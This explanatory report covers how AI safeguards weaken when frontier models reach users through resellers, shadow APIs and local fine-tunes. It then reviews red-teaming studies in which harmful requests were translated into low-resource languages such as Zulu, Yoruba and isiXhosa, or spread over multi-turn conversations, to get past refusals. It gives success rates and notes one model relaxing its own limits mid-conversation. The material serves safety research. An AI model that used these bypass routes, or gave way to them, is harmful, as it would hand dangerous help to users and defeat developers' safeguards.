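# AI safeguards when frontier models reach users through resellers, small developers and local fine-tunes

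## How frontier models reach users through other companies

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, known as developers, train them. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people use a frontier model without ever dealing with its developer, through a homework app, a clinic's software, a talking toy, a cloud company or a reseller's website. An intermediary is any party between the developer and the user, and the deployer is the organisation that offers the model to users in a product or service. The same company can be both an intermediary and the deployer, even if it has only two people.

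Developers use safeguards to protect users and anyone those users might harm. Some work inside the model, while others depend on someone along the way who can write instructions, read logs, answer complaints or cut off customers. If the company between the developer and the user lacks the staff for this work or permission to sell access, the safeguards that depend on people may stop working, and the user is unlikely to notice.

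### One message, five routes

A parent might ask how much of a common painkiller a child can safely take. Someone at risk of self-harm could ask a similar question, and a good answer depends on telling the two people apart.

When someone uses the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, one company runs the whole process. The user's message goes to servers that the developer controls, where software adds the developer's standing instructions before it. A filter may check the message, the model writes an answer, and a filter may check the answer. The user has an account with the developer, which keeps the record of the conversation.

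**An app built on the developer's API.** An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another's. The message now goes first to the app maker's server, which adds the app maker's instructions and forwards everything to the developer's endpoint, the network address for requests to a named model. The request includes a key that identifies the app maker as the paying customer, and the developer may know nothing about the parent. The legal relationships are similarly separate. xAI, the developer of Grok, states in its business terms that permission to build on its API creates no direct contract between xAI and the product's users.

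**Authorised cloud hosts**, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, rent out models from several developers with the developers' permission. The cloud company receives the user's message and returns the model's answer, and the developer may learn little about either. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's traffic, but not the content. Anthropic's older terms for Bedrock also provided for a notice when a customer submitted harmful content.

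Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, use the term **shadow API** for a service, also called a relay, that sells indirect access to proprietary frontier models in regions the developer has closed off. The service must also sell access on its own credentials and not disclose how it reaches the model. Once a customer's message reaches the relay, its path is unknown. The relay may forward it to the developer through an account of its own or send it to a different model. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified. Customers also cannot easily check which model they are using. *From Models to Services* (2026) lists verifying a closed model's identity, at the scale of a working service, among the field's open problems.

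**A local fine-tune of an open-weight model.** A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to add a language. A university group might download a model, fine-tune it on texts in its own language and run it on a rented machine. Users' messages never reach the original developer, which cannot step in. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* points out that a developer that has released its weights cannot decommission what others build with them.

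### The safeguards and what each one needs

A **refusal** is a trained habit of declining harmful requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Nearly all the expense comes before release, in producing examples and judgements for each kind of harm and, ideally, each language. Because the habit is stored in the weights, it goes wherever they go, and no intermediary has to pay for it.

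Fine-tuning can still weaken a model's safety training. The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it. A group that fine-tunes a model for Hausa doesn't intend to remove its refusals, but it is changing the same weights that produce them. A different model trained on the first one's answers may never learn to refuse. OpenAI restricts that practice in its *Usage policies* (2026) and warns that it "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over".

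A **system prompt** is a set of written instructions that software places ahead of the user's message. A children's clinic might use one to tell the model that it is answering parents and should direct emergencies to a nurse. Outside the developer's own app, the deployer writes the system prompt and keeps it in its own software. The extra text adds little to the price of a request. The larger cost is paying someone who knows the users well enough to write the instructions and who tests them again whenever the model changes.

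That work may matter more than the choice of model. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small and medium-sized enterprises, found that for firms with few resources, the model made far less difference than a configuration decision they had probably never consciously made. Vendors' evaluations specify the task precisely, so they are a poor guide to how the model will behave for someone who "described the job in a sentence". The finding concerns agents' compliance with a task, so it applies more directly to system prompts than to refusals.

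A **content filter** is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and can block them. It runs on the servers of whoever operates it: the developer in its own app and API, possibly the host on a cloud service, and only the local group in the case of a fine-tune. The Frontier Model Forum compares the running costs of several designs, though without prices:

- A general language model with an instruction to judge each message is the easiest to set up, but computing costs and delay grow with every message checked.
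- A classifier trained for the purpose takes more development work and is usually cheaper and faster in use. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion, are examples.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, needs the least computing. It generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

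A company that uses a closed model through an API cannot see the model's activations, so it cannot add a probe. It can run a ready-made filter if it has the hardware. For a small local fine-tune, the filter may be larger than the model it guards. The filter also has to work in the users' language.

A local deployer has to do more than filtering. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety system for small language models, divides the work into four decisions for a model that answers from retrieved documents: whether to admit a request, where to route it, what evidence the answer may rest on, and whether to release the answer.

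**Account monitoring** means watching a customer account's traffic for misuse, and warning or banning the customer. It can catch patterns that a filter judging one message at a time misses. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API, automated systems scan the traffic, and authorised staff may review a project that keeps looking suspicious. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. Its responses escalate from an email to usage limits, temporary suspension and account closure. A company doing the same would need storage, detection software, reviewers, an appeals process and a position on its users' privacy. The Frontier Model Forum calls human review slow and hard to scale. Messages in a language that few reviewers read may get no human review at all.

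The developer monitors the customer's account, and on the API route that account may carry traffic from thousands of people. The developer can therefore detect a problem in an app's traffic without knowing which person is responsible. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI reserved the right to ask a customer to suspend an offending end user's account, but someone at the customer has to be available to act on the request.

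A **usage policy** is the part of the contract that states what a model may be used for and what deployers must ensure. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its own apps, businesses on its API, customers of cloud hosts and authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. It bans unauthorised resale. Deployers need staff to meet some of its requirements. If an app recommends a dose for a particular child, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the parent receives it, and the parent must be told that AI produced it. The rule does not cover general information about the medicine. The model's developer needs lawyers to write the policy, and it needs to know who its customers are and have a way to penalise violations. Usually it cuts off access, which has no effect on a group that has already downloaded the weights.

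**Incident reporting** is how a user, deployer or researcher tells somebody who can act that a model has caused harm or nearly done so. Anthropic takes reports by email and through a feedback button in its products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describes a reporting feature for customised chatbots inside ChatGPT. Someone using a third-party app has no such button unless the app maker builds one. They can still email Anthropic, but only if they know that the app uses Claude. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI but lets deployers leave the model unnamed.

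A report is also hard to investigate without records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a deployment log preserve the model version that was live, the prompts, settings and guardrails around it, and who had authority to change them or roll them back. A small firm that kept none of this can tell the developer that an answer was dangerous, but may be unable to work out what caused it.

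### How contracts make deployers answerable

When a model reaches users through another company, its developer relies mainly on a contract with that company. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account." The customer must warn its users that factual statements in the model's answers may be false, and must cooperate when Anthropic asks to verify its identity and its use of the service. If its users break the usage policy and a third party brings a claim against Anthropic, the customer must defend Anthropic and cover the resulting costs. The terms cap most other liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to this duty, so a start-up with a small monthly bill could owe far more than it has ever paid Anthropic.

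OpenAI's terms are similar. Its May 2025 agreement makes customers responsible for people who use OpenAI's services through their applications, and forbids customers from reselling accounts or trading API keys. The current service terms require API customers to ensure that their end users also follow OpenAI's documentation.

There is a good case for placing the duty on the deployer, which chooses the audience, writes the system prompt and can speak to the user, while the developer may see only a stream of requests. But a company can accept that duty in standard online terms without having a reviewer, logs or a lawyer, or showing that it has them.

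Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It then dropped this advance check and relied on automated and manual monitoring for violations. Since 20 November 2026, platforms that give third parties direct access to its models have needed OpenAI's "prior review and approval". Apps that only use a model to power their features do not, so a small app maker can still start without approval.

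### Two meanings of "low-resource"

In language technology, a low-resource language has little text available for training and testing models. Researchers have set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. This shortage affects what the developer could teach the model and its filters. A low-resource intermediary, by contrast, lacks the staff, data, money or authorisation to run its own safeguards, and may work entirely in English.

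A language with little written material online tends to offer a small market, so a developer has less commercial reason to collect refusal examples in it or to hire reviewers who read it. Local universities and start-ups fill the gap, often by fine-tuning open-weight models, but the small market also leaves them short of money. Price is another reason to use open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues note that API pricing aimed at enterprises can be prohibitive for students and individual researchers.

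The people who reach models through intermediaries are only partly the same people who use poorly covered languages. Chinese is among the languages with the most text online, yet many of the researchers Zhang and colleagues found using shadow APIs work in China, where developers restrict access. A large, well-staffed company can also launch a product in a language its model handles badly. Failures in a poorly covered language are therefore not always the intermediary's fault, and failures at a small firm are not always caused by language.

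### What to expect on each route

The table below sets out what is expected of each safeguard, based on where it sits and who operates it. The cases test these expectations. "Travels with the model" means the developer supplies the safeguard and no other company has to do anything. "Needs the intermediary" means the safeguard works for the individual user only if a company in between does its share. "Absent" means nobody on the route has both the means and a reason to provide the safeguard.

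| Safeguard | Developer's own app | App on the developer's API | Authorised cloud host | Shadow API | Local fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | travels with the model | travels with the model | travels with the model | travels with the model | travels with the model |
| System prompt | travels with the model | needs the intermediary | needs the intermediary | needs the intermediary | needs the intermediary |
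| Content filter | travels with the model | travels with the model | needs the intermediary | travels with the model | needs the intermediary |
| Account monitoring | travels with the model | needs the intermediary | needs the intermediary | absent | needs the intermediary |
| Usage policy | travels with the model | needs the intermediary | needs the intermediary | absent | needs the intermediary |
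| Incident reporting | travels with the model | needs the intermediary | needs the intermediary | absent | needs the intermediary |

Several of the safeguards listed in the table are less secure than they look. Users of a shadow API get the advertised model's refusals and filters only if the relay really passes their messages to that model. A local fine-tune keeps the original model's refusals only to the extent that they survive the extra training. On the API route, the developer monitors the app maker's account but depends on the app maker to find and stop an individual user.

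The local groups and anonymous resellers in the last two columns need different remedies. A local group may be willing to run every safeguard but lack the means, so free tools, shared test data or a small grant could help. An anonymous reseller is already breaking the developer's terms and could lose the access it sells if a complaint reaches the developer.

The table has no row for language because language affects every row. Poor coverage of a language first threatens the safeguards that come with the model, since the developer built them from data in which that language hardly appears, while a weak intermediary threatens the safeguards that depend on an intermediary. A user who writes in a low-resource language to a service with few resources is exposed to both problems, and strong refusals in English are little evidence that this user is protected. This expectation would be wrong if refusals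 held up equally well across languages, if local fine-tunes kept them intact, or if small deployers ran their share of the safeguards as reliably as large ones.

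## Harmful requests in low-resource languages, tested from 2023 to 2026

Every route from developer to user relies on the model's refusals, and on some routes they are the only safeguard left. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models also refuse harmful requests in other languages by sending the same requests in English and in translation. Where refusals are less reliable in another language, users who want harmful help may switch to it, and users who already speak it may receive answers that the model would have withheld in English.

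### The first tests, on ChatGPT and GPT-4

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand. They counted an answer as a bypass if the model engaged with the harmful request, a rejection if it declined, and unclear if the answer was nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

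Fewer than 1% of the requests got through in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The rate was at most 14% in each of the eight languages with more text available.

The study's highest attack success rate, 79%, is the share of requests that got through in at least one of the four low-resource languages. It applies to an attacker who tries all four, so it overstates how often a request would get through for someone who uses only one. The lower rates for Hmong and Guarani are not a sign of good protection, because GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests and 18% of the Guarani ones. About two thirds of its answers in each language were unclear, and often it just named the language or translated the request into English.

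Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used better translations. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful English requests, which native speakers translated into nine languages. Three of the languages each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, three fall between 0.1% and 1%, and three are below 0.1%. The team tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 grade them, after finding that its labels closely matched human graders' on a smaller sample.

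They ran each request twice. The plain version represented an ordinary user who writes in another language. The second added a well-known English jailbreak, text meant to get a model to produce what it is trained to refuse. The table gives the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

| Languages | ChatGPT, plain | GPT-4, plain | ChatGPT, with jailbreak | GPT-4, with jailbreak |
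|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% | 81.9% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% | 81.5% | 37.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% | 79.4% | 44.8% |

For plain requests, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave harmful answers most often in the low-resource group, at about three times the rate in the high-resource group. Most of ChatGPT's increase came from Bengali, where the rate was 28%. Its rate in Swahili was 8%, the same as in Vietnamese and well below the 18% in Thai. GPT-4's results followed resource level more closely, with a higher rate in each of the three low-resource languages than in any of the other six.

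With the jailbreak added, the amount of text available in a language made little difference to how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers. It did so about four times in five in all three language groups, and nearly as often in English.

Deng and colleagues found a rate of 10% for GPT-4 in low-resource languages, while Yong and colleagues reported 79%. Most of the gap comes from the choice of languages and from counting a request as successful in the 79% figure if it worked in any of four languages. Bengali, for example, is classed as low-resource in the first study and mid-resource in the second. Both teams tested the same version of the model, and their results for shared languages are fairly close. The two studies found rates of 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali, and 3.7% and 3.5% in Arabic. Thai differed more, at 10.4% and 5.1%.

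Deng and colleagues also tested fine-tuning as a remedy. They had ChatGPT generate training examples from a small English starting set and translate them into the nine languages. Some examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and the rest paired ordinary questions with answers. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs cut the average harmful-response rate for plain non-English requests from 10.2% to 4.0%. For requests with the jailbreak added, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%.

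As the share of training examples that concerned safety rose from none to 30% to all, accuracy on small samples from two general multilingual tests fell from 47% to 41% to 35%. The team suspects that the refusals in the training data were too curt. Their method is cheap because it needs no human translators, but only a company able to fine-tune the model can use it.

The same study tested SeaLLM-v2, an open-weight model tuned for Southeast Asian languages. In Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, it gave harmful answers less often than either ChatGPT or GPT-4. In Bengali and Swahili, which were not among its target languages, its rates of harmful answers were 26% and 30%.

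### Seven commercial models in four African languages

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026), of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, repeated the experiment on newer models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They used Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu), all far below the 0.1% line.

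The researchers drew single requests from MultiJail and longer exchanges from a collection of 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model. They machine-translated this material, translated it back into English, and compared the result with the original on three measures of similarity. They kept only the 47 single requests and 55 conversations that scored well above the average for their language on all three.

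#### Single requests

Translation alone rarely led models to give harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them to more than 10% of requests, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). Every model had its lowest rate in English. The differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but with only 47 requests, the test may have been too small to detect a real one.

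Plain requests in Kiswahili show no clear drop in harmful responses since 2023, when the MultiJail study measured a rate of 7.9% for ChatGPT. Marx and Dunaiski, who also tested plain requests, conclude that changes to the models have made plain translation much less effective since then. As evidence, they cite MultiJail's rate of 83.5% for ChatGPT in Kiswahili, but that rate is for requests with the English jailbreak added.

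The Zulu results are better evidence for their conclusion. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 53% of harmful requests translated into Zulu, while six of the seven newer models complied with 10% or fewer. The two studies used different requests, but the close match between the earlier results for Bengali and Arabic suggests that the choice of requests doesn't explain a drop this large. The filter on translation quality may explain some of it, since Yong and colleagues used unfiltered machine translations. Commercial models probably now refuse plain harmful requests in Zulu far more often than GPT-4 did, but nobody has run the same requests on the old and new models to check.

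#### Conversations

Results were very different when the request was spread over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski replayed the user's side of each of the 55 conversations, one message at a time. The harmful-response rate ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in all three languages, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest in English.

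Averaged over the seven models, English had the highest rate of the five languages, so on average an attacker would have gained nothing by switching to another. However, the design makes this result likely, because the collection included only conversations that had already worked on some model before translation. This excluded any conversation that succeeds in isiZulu but fails in English.

The models also gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the harmful-response rates were lowest. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to poor machine translation, and report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success. Their explanation is plausible, but a model that understands isiXhosa poorly would produce much the same pattern. The study covers only four low-resource languages, and translation quality falls along with the amount of text available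 in each.

To separate the two, the researchers brought in three native speakers for each language except Kiswahili, which had one. They corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies. The overall harmful-response rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Replayed conversations, seven models | Live testers, three models | Range between testers |
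|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79.5–93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 69.4% | 89.4% | 86.7–91.0% |
| Kiswahili | 0.0095% | 62.3% | 63.3% | one tester |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29.2–78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 36.7–74.1% |

Marx and Dunaiski take the increase in isiXhosa and isiZulu as confirmation that bad translation, not strong refusals, had kept the earlier rates low, but the comparison is too uneven to confirm this. The replayed figures average all seven models, while the live testers used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in English, Afrikaans and Kiswahili, therefore lowers the replayed average but is missing from the live results. The live testers could also change their approach when a model resisted, which a replayed script cannot do, and they judged for themselves whether their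 conversations had ended in harmful content.

No translation was involved in English, yet its rate rose by 15 points, more than the 12 or 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu. A live tester and a different set of models could therefore account for the whole increase in those two languages.

The samples were also small. The published breakdown by model has 26 conversations per model in Afrikaans but only 9 in isiXhosa, where one conversation moves the rate by 11 points. The rates in that breakdown average 74% in isiXhosa and 79% in isiZulu. These match the best tester's results in each language, so the breakdown appears to leave out the other two testers. In isiZulu, the best tester succeeded more than twice as often as the worst, a much bigger difference than between replayed and live conversations.

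Despite these problems, the study still supports the narrower finding that persistent testers got harmful content out of these three models in more than half of their conversations in every language, including English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Marx and Dunaiski caution that developers keep updating their safeguards, so a repeat of the study could get different results.

### Fewer refusals in West African languages

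*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a much larger language gap for single requests. LSR (Linguistic Safety Robustness) is a benchmark for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, four languages spoken in Nigeria. Igala has about two million speakers and hardly appears in language-technology research. In January 2026, Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each language, each paired with an English one. The model refused about 90% of the English requests, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

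The order fits the idea that safeguards are weaker in languages that are less common online. But the English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages had a cultural setting, such as a historical story or a question about folklore, which might make a model more willing to answer in English too. Faruna argues that language is the main factor and reports that Gemini also refused culturally framed English requests at high rates, but gives no figures.

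The scoring could also have inflated the gap. Faruna's software looked for English refusal phrases, so a model that declined in Yoruba could be counted as having complied. The software also counted any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal, which would have the opposite effect. Each language was tested with 14 requests, so a single answer changes its rate by about seven percentage points. Faruna documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages, which shows that the failure happens but not how often.

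LSR also introduces a measure of how much refusals drop outside English, which Faruna calls refusal centroid drift. It is defined as 1 − R_L / R_EN, where R_EN is the refusal rate in English and R_L is the rate in the other language. A value of 0.5 would mean that the model refused half as often as in English. However, the published values are the difference between the two rates. For Igala, Faruna gives 0.55, which is 0.90 − 0.35, while the formula gives 0.61. Anyone comparing models on this measure would need to know which version was used.

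*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026) also covers Yoruba, along with Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. According to the study, this gap should not be read as 46 points more harm, because models often had trouble understanding the Yoruba requests. A model that misunderstands a request may neither refuse it nor help with it. The study therefore recommends publishing a comprehension rate next to any figure for refusals or harm.

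This helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. GPT-4o-mini refused far less often in Yoruba than in English, yet it gave harmful answers to no more than 10% of single requests in the four languages that Marx and Dunaiski tested. The first study counted refusals and the second counted harmful answers, so a confused reply would not count in either. Such a reply does not give an attacker usable instructions, but it also does not direct a Yoruba speaker who asks about self-harm towards help.

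Gemini 2.0 Flash understood requests in all three languages well and still gave few harmful answers. Aya 101's developers deliberately included Yoruba in its training data, but the model understood the language poorly and was easy to attack in English. Adding Yoruba to the training data was not enough to make the model competent or safe in that language.

### Small open-weight models

Local groups that fine-tune a model for their own language work with open-weight models, and for small ones the evidence is worse.

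*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which each have seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers translated 385 harmful AdvBench requests into 18 languages and sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text is available. Tier 1 includes English and Chinese, tier 2 Arabic and Korean, tier 3 Hindi and Swahili, and tier 4 Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording.

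Plain translation rarely worked on the commercial models but worked very well on Llama, Qwen and Aya. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in tier 1 and more than 70% in tiers 3 and 4, including 97% in Zulu and all of them in Yoruba. Qwen and Aya did better in tier 4, where they failed to refuse an average of about 55% and 35% of requests, but in Swahili both failed to refuse at least 95%.

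The researchers also tested three other ways of altering the text, including mixing two languages in one request. Some of these got past the models' safeguards even in languages with plenty of training text. With all conditions combined, refusals fell most between tiers 2 and 3. Llama refused most requests in 75% of the language and condition combinations in tier 2, but in only 31% in tier 3. For Qwen the share fell from 88% to 50%, and for Aya from 75% to 31%.

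Tier 3 includes Hindi and Indonesian, which are above the 0.1% threshold in the MultiJail study's classification. With small models, weak refusals therefore also occur in languages that researchers would not call low-resource. But the tier averages hide large differences between languages. Under plain translation, for example, Llama failed to refuse only 15% of the Hindi requests.

These percentages overstate how much harmful help the models gave. Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer as a successful attack unless their grading model classified it as a refusal. They removed incoherent answers first, but checked only each answer's language, length and characters, so a fluent answer to a misread question would pass. Models often misread Yoruba in the October study, so Llama's 100% in that language probably includes some confused answers.

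Even so, the failure to refuse matters for anyone building on these models. A group that downloads Llama to serve Yoruba speakers starts with a model that almost never refuses harmful requests in Yoruba, even before the group fine-tunes it. The group would need to train the model to refuse or put a filter in front of it.

### The languages developers test

A developer usually reports its own tests in a system card, a document published with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic began to report results in low-resource languages in February 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those results compare the accuracy of the model's answers in English and in other languages, so they measure ability. A model can answer exam questions correctly in a language and still fail to refuse harmful requests in it.

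Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests of whether the model refuses single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy. All seven languages are above the 0.1% line, so none is low-resource. The card gives one overall score for all seven, so a weakness in Hindi, for example, could go unnoticed.

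The card names no languages for its tests of longer conversations. In these tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful, much as the human testers did in the South African study. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed limits it had set earlier in a conversation, and calls this an area for improvement.

The same card shows how much the way users reach the model can matter, even in well-covered languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of the single harmful requests without a system prompt, as on a bare API connection, and to 99.5% in Anthropic's own app, where the company supplies one. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high without the prompt. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the prompt and 94% with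 it, a wider gap in percentage points.

Anthropic graded the single requests strictly and ran all of these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in its live service, so the failure rates are higher than customers would see. But the company urges API developers to add their own safety instructions. If a small app maker skips this step and its users write in Hausa, it is relying on refusals that Anthropic did not measure in Hausa or in that app.

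Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI and Google may also choose their test languages differently. The outside studies don't cover current systems, because all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Their results in Yoruba, isiZulu and Hausa are a reason to test the newest models in those languages.

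## Why refusals learned in English can fail in other languages

The tests so far measured how often models fail to refuse, not why. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may be too permissive in every language, or only in Swahili. The request may also have lost its harmful meaning in translation. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can retrain a permissive model and a local group can add a filter, but a mistranslated test needs correcting before anyone acts on its results.

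Some researchers look for causes by comparing many models' answers to the same requests and estimating what each failure depends on. This method also works for closed models. Others examine the numbers a model computes as it reads a request, which requires access to its weights.

### A statistical model of refusals

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing. (This Stanford team is not the Zhang team that studied shadow APIs.) The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so two students can be compared fairly even if one sat an easier exam. In the Stanford study, the students are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct.

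The team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on the 315 requests in MultiJail, in all ten of its languages. They ran most of the models at four sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, for a total of 61 combinations of model and setting. Each combination answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded them as safe or unsafe, and on a sample of 300 its verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

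The team's formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- **θ** (theta) is the model's general ability to answer safely.
- **δ** (delta) is how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English.
- **β** (beta) is how difficult the request is to handle safely in English.
- **γ** (gamma) is the difficulty that the language adds for all models and all requests.
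- **τ** (tau) is the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language.
- **α** (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- **σ** (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 2, β = 0 and δ = 0, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. For the same request in a language with γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, the difficulty rises by 1 and the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. The probability of an unsafe answer more than doubles, from 12% to 27%.

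A δ of −1, with γ and τ at zero, would also give 73%, so the team needed many models and many requests to tell the terms apart. If all models do worse on all Swahili requests, the drop counts toward γ. If only one model does worse, the drop counts toward δ, and if most models do worse on only one request, it counts toward τ.

The method also needs "anchors", requests that are about equally difficult in every language and can serve as fixed points. The team chose 40 with a statistical test, then checked the test on simulated data. When half of the simulated requests were harder outside English by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong. In a simulation closer to the real data that also affected half of the requests, 27% were wrong. The estimates of γ and τ are therefore less certain than the plain counts of unsafe answers.

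The team used the formula to predict each language's results from data on the other languages alone. Given one safe and one unsafe answer in the omitted language, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe about 87% of the time. Results in other languages are therefore some guide to which requests a model will handle badly in a language nobody has tested.

### Models that fail most often in English

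Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any of the other nine languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The pattern is less broad than this count suggests, because the Grok configurations are four models at four settings each and the DeepSeek ones are a single model. Counting each model once, six of 16 gave unsafe answers most often in English.

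Grok had a large gap between English and the other languages. Its configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the gap came from versions that answer without a reasoning step, where the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's reversal involves far fewer answers because its overall rate was only about 3%. GPT models often followed the expected pattern and failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

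The team repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual test set. Again 22 configurations failed most in English, this time out of 53, but they included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok than before. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not limited to Grok on one test set. The result also means that a model's weakest language can depend on the requests chosen, so a deployer should not assume from one test that a model is safer outside English.

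The study's low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It did not cover Yoruba, Hausa or Zulu, so a model that did worst in English among the ten languages tested could still do worse in Yoruba. Most of the models tested were smaller, cheaper commercial ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku.

A low rate of unsafe answers can also mean that the model did not understand the question. The team used GPT-4.1-mini to check Grok's answers for signs of this and found them in 2.2% of answers across the three low-resource languages, from 0.7% in Bengali to 4.0% in Javanese. Leaving those answers out hardly changed the unsafe-answer rates, and English remained the least safe by at least six percentage points.

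However, the check counted a model as having understood if it engaged with the content at all, so the real share of misunderstandings could be higher than 2.2%. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which is harder to explain as misunderstanding.

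### What translation errors explain

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of one request in one language. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations, and their ratings barely correlated with τ.

Marx and Dunaiski found a much stronger link between translation quality and successful attacks, but other differences between their languages could explain that link. The Stanford team avoided this problem by comparing requests within each language.

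A few bad translations still had large effects. In Bengali, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, and more than half of the answers counted as unsafe. The car theft request accounts for seven of the 15 highest values of τ, each in a different language. The study's finding that language gaps are largest for theft therefore depends partly on this one request.

In all, the native speakers found noticeable problems or worse in 106 of the 945 translations (11%), although MultiJail's creators had used native-speaking translators. Harmful-response rates based on MultiJail, including the earlier ones for ChatGPT and GPT-4, therefore contain some error from the translations.

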